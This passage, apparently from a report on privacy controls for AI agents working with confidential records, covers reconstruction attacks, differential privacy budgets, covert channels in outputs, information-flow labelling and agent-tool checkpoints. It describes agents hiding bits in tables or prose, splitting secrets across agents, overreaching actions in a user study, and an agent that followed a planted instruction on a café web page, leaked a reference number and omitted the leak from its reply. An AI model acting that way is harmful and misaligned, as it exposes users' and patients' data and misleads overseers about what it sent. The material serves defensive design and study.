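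A minimum count can protect patients because a statistic about them usually becomes safer as it covers more people. It would not help with a finding about what makes a virus spread more easily, because the danger comes from the finding itself. Drawing on more experiments makes such a finding more reliable, and so potentially more dangerous. The finding might also fit in one plain sentence, which a checker without the right training could approve as harmless.

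Membership inference would also miss the danger from a model that memorised no single experiment but might still give useful advice to someone who wanted to cause harm. Staff would need to test what the model can do, with specialists choosing the tests and judging the answers. These are inferences from how the existing checks work. The same difficulty arises when an agent looks for security flaws in a company's software, because its report may help an attacker even if it contains no information about any person.

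### A rule for agents' files

Baragilly and colleagues' preference for plain text suggests a stricter rule for agents. An operator should release only files in formats that the checking program can parse in full, with no part unaccounted for. Anything else should be rebuilt from source material that a checker has reviewed. The rule and the table below are inferences from the Birmingham cases, and nobody has yet tested them on agents.

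| What the agent made | What it submits for checking | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Column names and numbers as plain text | A new file written by the checking program |
| Chart | The numbers and the plotting instructions | A chart drawn from the approved numbers |
| HTML report | The text and tables | A page built from the approved text and tables |
| Notebook | The code without stored results | The approved code |
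| Log | Entries from a fixed list, such as "run finished" | The approved entries |
| Trained model | The model, its training code and its settings | Usually nothing |

The checking program should write a new file even when the agent's version looks fine. If it copies only the names and numbers from a spreadsheet, it leaves out hidden sheets, comments and embedded files. This would have removed the spreadsheets from the Birmingham report. Staff should also build charts and reports somewhere without access to the records, because a script with access could put the records back into the output.

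The program should round numbers as well. Computers often store about 15 digits when a reader needs three. The 12 spare digits can carry about 40 bits, so a table with 100 cells could hold roughly 500 hidden characters. Rounding removes the spare digits without making the table less useful.

Code needs more care because a checking program can parse a script completely and still miss the real identifiers in a line such as "exclude patients 1048213 and 1093377". The program could list every number and piece of text written into the script for a person to check quickly. It could also delete the comments, though this would make the code harder for others to understand.

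Rebuilding a trained model gives much less protection. If staff rerun the approved training code inside the environment, they can be sure that nobody has slipped extra data into the file. But the new model will have been trained on the same patients' data and may memorise the same details, so it would still have to pass attack tests before it could leave the environment.

The rule is weakest for ordinary prose. A program can scan every character of an agent's two-page summary without detecting that "the bus driver who came in after the Easter crash" identifies a particular patient. A person has to read the summary, and the operator can make that easier by limiting its length.

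Human researchers might find these restrictions irritating, especially if they had spent a week on an interactive report. An agent can redo the report as text and tables in a few minutes, so an operator has much less reason to make exceptions for agents.

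## Limiting what many outputs reveal together

Staff can check every table and file that leaves an environment and still release too much, because readers can combine each new output with earlier ones. The simplest case is subtracting one hospital table from another, as in the village example. With dozens of totals, a reader can work out figures that no single table contains, and a checker who looks at one table at a time won't notice the risk.

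### Five totals and four businesses

Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, describes a county with a brewery and a bottling company in each of two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Cynthia Dwork is a Harvard computer scientist who helped to invent differential privacy. Suppose a statistical office publishes no figure for any single business, only these totals (the staff numbers are invented):

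| Published total | Businesses included | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| North Bend | Its brewery and its bottler | 50 |
| South Bend | Its brewery and its bottler | 40 |
| Brewing | Both breweries | 65 |
| Bottling | Both bottlers | 25 |
| Publicly owned | North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler | 55 |

The brewing and publicly owned totals add up to 120, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend business once. Subtracting South Bend's 40 employees leaves 80, so the North Bend brewery has 40, and the other three figures follow. Many sets of staff numbers would fit without the publicly owned total. Adding the last table lets a reader work out every business's figure, although that table looks no different from the others.

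A minimum count of three would block all five totals, but the same method works on totals that meet the minimum. Suppose the office instead published the total for every group of three businesses, giving 50, 65, 75 and 80. Each business appears in three of these totals, so their sum, 270, is three times the county total of 90. Subtracting each published total from 90 gives the staff of the business it leaves out. All four totals would also pass the dominance tests at SACRO's default limits.

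### How much error prevents reconstruction

An office might hope to prevent this by making each figure slightly wrong. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how wrong the figures would have to be. They imagined a database with one yes-or-no fact about each of *n* patients, such as whether the patient has HIV. An attacker can name any group of patients and ask how many have it, and the database answers with some error.

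Dinur and Nissim proved that if the errors are well below √*n*, the attacker can recover the fact for nearly everyone using linear programming, an ordinary computing method. The number of questions needed grows only a little faster than *n*. For 10,000 patients, √*n* is 100, but the theorem describes what happens as *n* grows, so it does not give an exact safe error for a particular hospital.

An easier version of the proof shows why small errors offer so little protection. Suppose the attacker has the database's answer for every possible group of patients, and each answer is within 5 of the true count. The attacker then looks for any list of patients' statuses that fits every answer to within 5. The patients whom this list wrongly marks as having HIV form a group whose true count is zero, so the database's answer for that group was at most 5 and the list's count is at most 10. The list therefore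 wrongly marks at most 10 patients as having HIV and, by the same reasoning, at most 10 as not having it. It is right about at least 9,980 of the 10,000.

Nobody could ask about every possible group, since 10,000 patients can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ groups. The stronger theorem is alarming because asking about a manageable number of random groups is enough. It also applies whatever the source of the errors. Rounding every count to the nearest ten produces errors of up to 5, so rounding alone would not protect a large database that answered enough questions.

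Real attackers can rarely choose arbitrary groups of patients, although the attack on DataSHIELD came close by placing made-up lists on the server. The theorem therefore does not show whether the tables an office actually publishes are dangerous.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tested this on its own 2010 census, from which it had published more than 150 billion statistics, almost 500 for each person counted. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild a record for each of the 308.7 million people, listing the person's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. A block is the smallest area in the census and can have only one resident.

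The Bureau had stricter rules for individual records than for tables. It released only a sample of records and gave no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. Tables could cover a single block because the Bureau assumed that combining people's records into totals made the data safer. Its main protection for the tables was swapping, which exchanges the locations of some households before the totals are calculated.

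One of the rebuilt blocks, in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The steps were simple:

1. Tables of sex by age list everyone in the block, including one man aged 67 to 69 and two women aged 70 to 74.
2. A table of race counts four White and 12 Black residents.
3. Another table gives the sex and age group of the White residents: the man aged 67 to 69, a woman aged 55 to 59 and both women aged 70 to 74.
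4. A similar table covers the Black residents, and a table of ethnicity shows that nobody in the block is Hispanic.

Only one set of 16 records fits these tables, so anyone who knows the name and age of the man aged 67 to 69 can look up his race and ethnicity.

For larger blocks, an attacker needs software that solves the tables as a system of equations. Abowd and colleagues also calculated how far two solutions for the same block could differ. When they grouped most ages into bands, as the block tables do, 70% of blocks, with 97 million residents, had only one solution. An attacker could do the same calculation using only public data, and would know which blocks these were. An earlier version of the attack, without two of the race tables, had found single solutions for blocks with 83 million residents, so those two tables exposed another 14 million people.

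The rebuilt records matched the confidential census responses for 91.9% of people when ages were in bands, but for only 46.6% when the exact age had to match.

### How much of this was chance

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau's earlier match rate of 46.48% meant little without a comparison to guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks with a realistic mix of ages and sexes, then drew random pairs such as "female, 34". Somebody in the block matched the pair in 52.6% of cases. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's figure.

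The Bureau's match rate was also higher in large blocks than in small ones. Lucky guesses would produce this pattern, because a guess is more likely to match someone when a block has more people. A real reconstruction should work best in small blocks, where there are fewer people to confuse.

Abowd and colleagues reply that a fair test must match each real person only once. In the simulation, ten guesses of "female, 34" could all count as correct because of one woman. But they accept part of the criticism. They linked the rebuilt records to names in commercial marketing data and checked the race and ethnicity this assigned to each person. Nationally, the attack did slightly worse than assuming everyone shared the majority race and ethnicity of their block.

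Guessing that a person belongs to the largest racial and ethnic group in their block fails for people outside that group. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked separately at people outside it who were the only ones of their sex and age group in the block, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction.

| Method | Correct for everyone it tried | Correct for these exposed people |
|---|---|---|
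| Reconstruction from the tables | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Guess the block's most common race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's population | 39.9% | 20.9% |

The right-hand column shows that chance does not explain the results for this group. Someone can learn that most residents of a block are White without learning anything from any one resident's census form. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* similarly argues that the Bureau intends people to be able to infer a block's majority. But a correct answer about the one person who differs can come only from that person's own response.

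An attacker using the commercial data could try to identify 587,000 people in this small group, and one with accurate names and ages for everyone could have tried 2.4 million with nearly the same accuracy. Ruggles and Van Riper were therefore right that the national match rate measured the danger poorly, but wrong to conclude that reconstruction performs little better than chance.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables. The objection still holds against claims about exact ages, but it is mostly answered for ages in bands, because later work found a single solution in 70% of blocks.

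Ruggles and Van Riper also doubted that anyone would go to such trouble to learn a person's age and race, which are often available elsewhere. That objection is fair for the facts in the experiment. Abowd and colleagues say the same method could reveal more sensitive facts, such as a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but they did not test this. The effort involved is also a weaker defence now that an AI agent can write and run the software.

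A single research project releases far fewer figures than a census, so its outputs are unlikely to let anyone rebuild a whole dataset. A service that lets hundreds of agents publish tables from the same records could come much closer to a census in the number of figures it releases, which would increase that risk. This is an inference, and nobody has measured the effect.

### What differential privacy promises

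Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* explains that results can still reveal information about individuals even when an organisation fully controls who gets the data, where they go and what people use them for. Differential privacy limits this by adding randomness to the results and measuring how much any one person's data could have affected them.

Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are the same except that one of them includes an extra person. A method *M* of producing results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

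Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Here exp(ε) means 2.718 raised to the power ε. With ε at 0.1, adding or removing one person can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. With ε at 1, the limit is 2.72 times. Suppose a neighbour knows everyone else in a cancer dataset and thinks there is a 1% chance that you are in it. After seeing a result with ε at 1, the neighbour could raise that estimate to at most about 2.7%.

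The usual way to protect a count is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, which makes large errors exponentially rarer than small ones. The distribution's scale, *b*, is the average size of the error. One patient can change a count by at most 1, and shifting the distribution by 1 changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most exp(1/*b*). Setting *b* to 1/ε limits this factor to exp(ε), as the definition requires.

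The definition also limits what many releases reveal together. If one result can become at most exp(ε₁) times as likely and another at most exp(ε₂) times, the pair can become at most exp(ε₁ + ε₂) times as likely. An operator can therefore set a total ε in advance, called a privacy budget, and subtract each release's ε from it. Repeating a question to average out the noise also uses up the budget.

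Suppose a hospital sets a total of 1 and divides it equally among its counts. The last column uses the 412 admissions from the asthma example.

| Counts | ε for each | Noise scale | Average error in a count of 412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.4% |
| 200 | 0.005 | 200 | 49% |

With 200 counts, the noise would ruin the study. The admission rate was 8% among patients who switched inhalers and 10% among the others. An error of 200 in the count of 412 would change the 8% to 4% or 12%.

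The hospital can add much less noise by planning its questions. If the 200 counts are cells of one table and each patient belongs to only one cell, a patient can affect only one count. Every cell can then use the full budget of 1, with a noise scale of 1. The larger noise is necessary when the same patient may appear in all 200 counts, as happens when an agent keeps redefining a group.

The hospital could also accept a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a tiny probability that the limit does not hold. If that probability is one in a million, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of about 76 can protect the 200 overlapping counts, compared with 283 for the Laplace noise in the table. This is much less noise, but still too much for the asthma study.

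### Why many statistical offices are reluctant

Noise distorts small counts the most, and these are often the counts people need. An average error of 200 hardly matters in a city of 500,000 but would make a village's population count meaningless. Ruggles and Van Riper warned that noise in every figure below state level would harm social, economic and health research.

The Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census anyway. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data, the attack was right about only 21.7% of the exposed people, roughly what guessing in proportion to the block's population would achieve. When half of all households were swapped instead, the attack was still right 76.4% of the time. They concluded that the available alternatives would either fail to protect people or damage the figures used to draw voting districts.

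The American government has since rejected that approach. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned adding random noise to any statistical product from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The two bureaus must normally use coarser figures, such as rounded numbers or wider categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. The ban responds to concerns that noise had made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

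Dwork argues that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. The Census Bureau itself says that the permitted methods can reduce the detail it publishes, especially about small areas and groups. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines points out in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away a tool does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and privacy. In the case of the four businesses, for example, the totals together gave exact answers even though each one was already coarse.

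Wider categories lose information, as added noise does, and they don't limit what many releases reveal together unless someone tracks the combinations. The complaint about accuracy from the order's supporters is still reasonable, since anyone who reads a noisy table as exact will draw wrong conclusions.

Despite the ban, outside researchers who use the Bureau's data in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center may still use noise in their reports if they state that their views are their own. A hospital or company that runs agents on its own records may also use noise.

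### Counting the bits in an output

An operator can set a cruder limit without knowing anything about the data, by counting how many different outputs an agent could submit. A table with 40 cells, each holding a whole number from 0 to 999, has 1,000⁴⁰ possible versions. It can therefore carry at most log₂(1,000⁴⁰), or about 399, bits, however the agent encodes information. Rounding every cell to the nearest ten leaves about 100 possible values per cell and lowers the limit to about 266 bits.

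For comparison:

| Secret | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Which of two companies a firm plans to buy | 1 bit |
| One person among 500,000 | 19 bits |
| A random 12-character password | 79 bits |
| Which of 500,000 people have a disease that affects 1% of them | 40,000 bits |

The rounded table could therefore be used to identify 14 people or leak three passwords. Leaking the full list of patients with the disease would take about 150 such tables. So a limit on output size works well against bulk theft but does little to protect short secrets.

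These figures are upper limits. An accurate table uses most of its capacity for its findings, so an agent would have to falsify the results to fill every cell with a coded message. If a trusted program calculates the table, the agent can encode a message only in its choice of what to calculate, which can convey about 10 bits if there are 1,000 approved tables. The accurate results may still reveal something about the patients.

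The count must include everything the agent can vary, such as titles, file names, the order of the rows and the time of submission. Otherwise the agent could use one of Lampson's covert channels to get around the limit. Setting a useful limit for prose is also hard. A two-page summary of 6,000 characters could carry up to about 39,000 bits, nearly enough for the whole list of patients. Text that dense would look like gibberish, and a checker would notice it, but fluent sentences can also hide a message, with fewer bits per character.

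### What each limit leaves open

Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset, so it does not cover every secret an agent might find. For example, adding noise to published counts does not stop an agent from copying a password from a configuration file into a report.

Differential privacy is also designed to let facts about large groups come out. If a company's records show that half its customers are about to leave, a noisy count will show it. For smaller groups, the protection weakens with each additional person. With ε at 1, the records of a family of five can together make a result up to exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as it would be without them.

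A more serious problem arises if the agent has already read the raw records. Suppose it publishes a noisy table by age if a particular patient has HIV, and one by district if not. Both tables have enough noise, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis. The probability of publishing the table by age is 1 if the patient has HIV and 0 if not, and no finite ε allows that difference.

The same is true of human researchers, who normally see the records before deciding what to publish. To keep the guarantee, the operator has to hide the records and show the agent only noisy answers. The agent can then choose its next question freely, because everything it knows about the data has already been counted against the budget. This would suit services that run code on hidden records. According to Bailie and Gong, offices that check researchers' results this way typically apply further controls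 before release, such as random noise. If an agent has to read the records, the operator could instead fix the list of questions before the agent starts.

A limit on output size still works when the agent has read everything, because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows. But it treats a harmless average and a patient's diagnosis the same if they take up the same number of bits.

| Risk | Privacy budget | Limit on size |
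|---|---|---|
| Many accurate counts expose one patient | Limits this, if the agent sees only noisy answers | Limits the total, but a few bits may be enough |
| An agent leaks a password | No protection | Prevents a full leak if the limit is smaller than the password |
| An agent reveals a fact about a whole group | Little or no protection | Little protection if the fact is short |
| An agent that has read the records encodes a message in its choices | The guarantee fails | Limits the length of the message |

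An operator who must protect passwords and patients' records would need both limits, as well as the ordinary checks on each output. Keeping passwords out of the agent's reach would be even better.

### One budget for many agents

Everything released about the people in a dataset affects their privacy, no matter who asked for it. If a hospital gives each of 50 agents its own budget of 1, the total is 50, and exp(50) is so large that the privacy guarantee is meaningless. The hospital therefore has to set one budget for the dataset, which all the agents share. Twenty agents that request ten overlapping counts each use as much of that budget as one agent that requests 200, so if the budget is 1, each count needs noise with a scale of 200.

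A shared budget could work like this:

1. An agent submits a question and the ε it wants to spend.
2. A program outside the agent's control checks whether anyone has already asked the same question. If so, it returns the earlier answer at no cost.
3. Otherwise, it subtracts the ε from the dataset's remaining budget before running the query, so that two agents cannot spend the same amount at once.
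4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering new questions.

These steps are an inference from how privacy budgets add up. The last one would be the hardest to accept. Researchers often want to use a dataset for decades, and a careless agent could use up the whole budget in an afternoon. The operator would have to ration the budget between projects and keep some for questions nobody has thought of yet. Issuing a new budget each year would not solve this, because earlier results would still be public and the total privacy loss would keep growing.

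Patients also appear in more than one dataset. A hospital, a family doctor and a disease registry may each hold records of the same diagnosis and each have a budget of 1. For someone who combines their results, the budgets add up to 3, which none of the three organisations can see from its own accounts.

When limiting output size, the operator should also add up the bits from all agents that can communicate or read the same secret, not only the bits from a single task. Otherwise, an agent could split a 79-bit password among eight agents that may each send ten bits, and someone outside could put the pieces together.

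A service that cannot accept noise in its tables could keep a searchable record of every table it releases. Before each new release, software could calculate how many sets of records fit the new table and all the earlier ones, as Abowd and colleagues did for census blocks. If only one set fitted some group of patients, the service would hold the new table back. This check would have caught the fifth total in the brewery example. It might be slow for large datasets with many variables, and it would miss what a reader could work out by combining the tables with outside knowledge. An agent could also learn something about the records from a refusal, as it could from SACRO's feedback.

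## Following data through an agent's work and into its outside actions

A privacy budget works best when an agent releases its results through one controlled exit. But many agents also have to send information out while they work, through web searches, emails, bookings and payments. Each of these actions is a release, because someone outside learns what the agent sent. Even a search for a rare drug and a village name may reveal information about a patient to the search engine.

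These releases come too quickly for a person to check each one. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 723 everyday tasks using imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The agent made an average of 18.5 outside calls per task, about one every eight seconds. A program therefore has to decide what may leave, and to do so it must track where the contents of each call came from.

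### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control labels data and carries the labels to everything derived from those data. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) gives an example of a policy it enforces, that an attacker should not be able to infer secret inputs from a system's outputs. Access control and encryption do not directly enforce such a policy. Access control restricts who may open a file but not what they do with the contents, and encryption stops protecting data once someone decrypts them.

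The method has four steps:

1. **Label the source.** The system records what each item is and who may receive it.
2. **Carry the label.** Anything made from a labelled item gets the same label. If it draws on several items, it gets all their labels.
3. **Compare at the exit.** Before anything leaves, the system checks that every label allows this recipient.
4. **Declassify only by a stated rule.** A rule may remove or relax a restriction for a particular piece of information.

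Suppose a patient's record may go only to the ward team and the family doctor, and the staff rota only to the ward team and the switchboard. A message that draws on both may then go only to the ward team, because no other recipient is allowed to receive both.

The table follows an agent that summarises a patient's record for the ward team and, in a later task, tries to email the summary to an outside physiotherapy clinic.

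| Step | Labels that travel | A mark on the original file only |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the record | The agent's working text gets the label "ward team only" | The file has the mark "do not export" |
| It writes a summary | The summary gets the label | The summary has no mark |
| It saves the summary as a new file | The system stores the label with the file | The new file has no mark |
| It opens the file in a later task | The label returns with the text | Nothing shows where the text came from |
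| It tries to email the clinic | The system blocks the email | The email leaves |
| The clinic needs an appointment time | A rule releases "Tuesday, 10:00" and nothing else | The clinic already has the whole summary |

UK Biobank's non-downloadable marking worked like the right-hand column.

An agent's choice between two harmless messages can reveal a diagnosis, so the system must also label anything that depended on a decision involving labelled data.

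A good declassification rule releases very little. In an example from *MNC* (2026), a meeting organiser needs to know when everyone is free, but not people's private reasons for being busy. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lets a model propose what to release, but trusted code must check that the proposal has a narrow form, such as a time interval rather than a free-text explanation, and must decide where it can be sent. In *Agent libOS* (2026), approval for an exceptional release covers only the exact contents and recipient, expires at a deadline, and can be used only once. The original data keeps its label, so the agent cannot reuse the approval for a different email.

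### GAAP

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that applies these steps to personal assistants. Suppose a user asks an agent to check in for a flight. The model writes a short plan that refers to the user's passport number by name, without seeing the number. GAAP runs the plan, fills in the actual number and tracks its label from one step to the next.

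Before each outside call, GAAP works out which private items would reach which recipients. If the user has already allowed or refused that disclosure, GAAP applies the earlier decision. Otherwise it asks the user and normally saves the answer. The company that runs the model counts as an outside recipient, so GAAP also needs permission to show the model a private value. A planted instruction may change the plan, but every call in the new plan still has to pass the same check.

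GAAP relies on a description of each tool to determine who receives which data. An email tool's description identifies the addressee as a recipient. A food-ordering tool's description may specify that the reply can contain the order but never the password. Without a description, GAAP treats a service's reply as possibly containing anything the service has received.

GAAP uses a log of past disclosures to relabel data that returns to the agent. If the agent writes a social security number to a file and opens the file in a later task, GAAP puts the label back on the contents. It does the same when an airline returns a passport number in a booking confirmation.

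Stanley and colleagues tried seven kinds of attack on 20 tasks, and none succeeded against GAAP. All seven succeeded on some tasks against an unprotected agent, and five did so when an AI judge reviewed each call. The test is small, but the result follows from the design, because GAAP's protection works without recognising attacks, as long as the tool descriptions are correct and the permissions are sensible.

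On two public benchmarks, the protection raised the average time per task from 28 to 188 seconds and the total bill from $28.25 to $80.78. The agent did about as well as the unprotected one on the first benchmark and 10% worse on the second. Those runs assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so they do not measure how much work refusals would prevent. In a separate run of 100 tasks, GAAP prompted the user an average of 1.5 times per task, compared with 3.8 when it did not save permissions.

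GAAP does not protect private data that users type into their requests. It also does not stop harmful actions that disclose nothing, such as deleting the wrong file. It would have been little help in the Medicare breach, where the harm came from an agent getting into a system rather than from sending private data out. GAAP is also designed for agents that use tools with clearly defined inputs and outputs. An agent that analyses data by writing its own programs is much harder to follow.

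### When labels spread too far

Labels tend to accumulate. Under one early computer security scheme, if someone writing a secret report looked up a word in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary became secret too. Similarly, if an agent makes 20 calls and the third opens a patient's record, everything it does afterwards might depend on that record. A cautious system would then restrict 18 of the 20 calls, including many that have nothing to do with the patient. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end of this process, when every item has every label and the labels are useless.

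Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread through groups of agents, using random tasks of linked tool calls and no language model. Spreading the work over more agents kept more calls unrestricted, because each agent had seen less data. Limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. But adding agents creates more connections to monitor. If all the agents can talk to one another, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190.

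Even a network with every direct link the task needed could not stop the spread. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, routing messages through a central coordinator restricted only about five percentage points more calls than that ideal network. Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need safe ways to declassify information.

Another approach is to drop labels from inputs that did not affect the result. This is difficult because a model mixes everything it has read, so nobody can look up which sentence influenced its answer. In tests from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an existing tracker called FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 cases where the labelled data had not affected the outgoing call. It also missed 23 of 40 cases where the data had affected the call through a decision. The tracker that the paper proposes raised one false alarm and missed three cases, though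 on the paper's own benchmark.

With an agent built on a small model, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real data flow in 3.9% of runs. That rate may be acceptable for restaurant bookings, but it would leave a label missing in about 39 of 1,000 tasks with patients' records.

Stanley and colleagues report no problem with labels spreading in their 20 tasks. GAAP usually hides private values from the model, so it can label each item separately. But once the user lets the model read a value, GAAP puts that value's label on every call in the next plan. An agent that has to read whole letters would lose much of the benefit of separate labels.

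### Data Flow Control

Labels that name permitted recipients cannot easily express a rule such as "release this only as an average over many people". Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, handle such rules inside a database, where the system can trace each row of a result to the records behind it. In their main example, an agent prepares tax returns from people's receipts under three rules:

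- A result may leave only if more than one person's receipts contributed to it.
- Every expense the agent enters must come from a real receipt.
- The agent may deduct no more than half the cost of a meal.

The system adds the checks to the agent's query before the database runs it. If an agent asks for the average hospital stay in each village, the database can also count the different patients behind each average and leave out any village with fewer than ten. This would make a minimum count compulsory, whereas a researcher can get around SACRO's check by leaving out "acro".

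The checks added almost no time on average across five database systems. An older method, which records the full origin of every row, made two of the test queries at least 20 times slower. Summers and Wu also compared the system with GPT-5.2 on 1,000 updates, 30% of which broke a rule. Both blocked every bad update and allowed every good one, but the model took roughly 100 times as long.

Data Flow Control checks one query at a time, so it would not stop a reader from identifying the village patient by subtracting one table from another. It also does not yet cover some kinds of query, including those that subtract one set of records from another. Summers and Wu have not yet studied how easily people can write the rules.

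The first rule in the tax example protects privacy by requiring a result to draw on more than one contributor, unless the user is a database administrator. In the worked example, the agent inherits an administrator's role, so the exception allows a result based on one person's receipt. An operator could prevent this by giving the agent its own account with fewer rights.

### Who writes the rules

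Rules that seem safe can also fail in combination. Suppose a shop may see four digits of a customer's 16-digit card number to confirm a purchase. If the rule does not specify which four, someone can ask for different digits each time and have the whole number after four purchases.

Ordinary users find it hard to commit to any rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. In another, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading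 private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, while the group that judged every action blocked 60%. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the user approved them when asked.

Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, so the comparison was not fully random, and nobody had real money or messages at stake. A hospital's data manager would probably write better rules. Still, GAAP prompts its users with similar questions and enforces their answers even when they answer carelessly. It normally saves those answers and applies them again the next time.

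### A checkpoint between the agent and its tools

An organisation can take these decisions away from the user. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) put a checking program between an agent and its tools. The data's owner sets limits for all agents, and rules for a particular agent can only tighten them. The program can refuse a call, hold it for a person's approval, or narrow it. It then removes forbidden records and fields from the reply before the agent receives it. Unlike GAAP, the program does not track data after the agent has received them, so it relies on keeping secrets from the agent.

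All the researchers work for Redpanda Data, which uses a fuller version of the system. They tested a simplified version on 71 office tasks with imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two programs for managing work requests. The full experiment had 3,621 trials. The table gives results for four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with and without six written rules about handling data.

| Outcome | No written rules | Written rules | Written rules and checkpoint |
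|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The final answer repeated a protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| The agent made a forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Task fulfilled, according to the main AI judge | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Useful work done without a breach | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The written rules led agents to reveal less in their answers but barely reduced what they read. An AI reviewer that saw only the agent's messages did little better. In a comparison using one model, 58.6% of trials with the reviewer had a failure, compared with none with the checkpoint. The reviewer did worse because it acted after the tools had returned data or made changes. An airlock that checks only an agent's final report would have the same weakness.

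The raw figures overstate the benefit somewhat, because some scenarios had more tasks than others. With equal weight for each scenario, the checkpoint reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a plausible range of 27.7 to 54.9. The fall in fulfilled tasks is also hard to apply to ordinary work, because the policy required the checkpoint to deny or hold 12 of the 71 tasks and to let only five through unchanged. On those five, agents fulfilled the request 90% of the time. The study did not test whether the system could safely resume a held call after someone approved it, an ability that an agent making payments would need.

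The failure figures came from software logs, but two AI judges decided whether a task was fulfilled and whether an answer revealed a protected fact in different words. They agreed on fulfilment in 87.2% of trials and on disclosure in 94.5%. Agreement on disclosure was easier to reach because most answers disclosed nothing, and the agreement score for disclosures themselves was only 73.3%. These rates imply that both judges found a disclosure in about 270 trials and only one did in about 200. No person settled the disagreements, so the counts of indirect disclosures are rough.

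### Facts that leak without being repeated

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full checkpoint, the agent's answer contained an exact email address that the checkpoint had hidden. The agent had worked it out from a visible name and the organisation's usual pattern for addresses. Labels would not have prevented this, because the guess came from information the agent was allowed to use. An operator would have to hide the pattern or the name as well, or accept that the address could be guessed.

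Another agent could not see the email addresses but could search by them. A search for "@partner" returned a count of two records, and searches for "yara" and "singh" returned one each. The checkpoint had removed the addresses from every reply, but the counts still revealed parts of them. One AI judge classified this as a disclosure of protected facts, while the other classified it as revealing only that protected data existed.

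Strict label tracking could have caught the searches, since each count depended on a hidden address. But it would also have labelled every harmless count that used the same field. Millstone and colleagues compare the problem to combining permitted statistics from a database. They suggest rounding counts, setting minimum group sizes and limiting the number of queries, but tested none of these. A limit measured in bits would also restrict how much such answers could reveal.

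Filters that scan an agent's messages for forbidden content face a similar difficulty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends them only as a last line of defence, mainly for structured fields, because ordinary language is too ambiguous. It also recommends giving agents placeholders in place of private values, much as GAAP does. A placeholder prevents an agent from quoting a diagnosis in a message, but the agent may still infer the diagnosis from the name of the clinic.

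### Logging each disclosure before it happens

CORDE, the system that Shiina and colleagues built, runs the agent on hardware that hides the agent's memory from the service provider. It lets a user's data leave only after saving the exact contents, the recipient and a reason in a log on separate protected hardware. The system numbers each user's entries and signs the latest number, so the user can tell if the provider has removed one.

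This added only 0.44% to the average time per task. All 13,402 requests that reached the imitation services matched an entry in the log. The agent completed 13.3% of its tasks, but it did equally well without the log, so logging did not cause the low completion rate.

A demonstration shows both the value of the log and its main weakness. A user gave the agent a confidential reference number and told it not to share it. Later, the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a planted instruction to open another web address that included the reference number, and the agent followed it. Its reply gave the opening hours and did not mention the leak.

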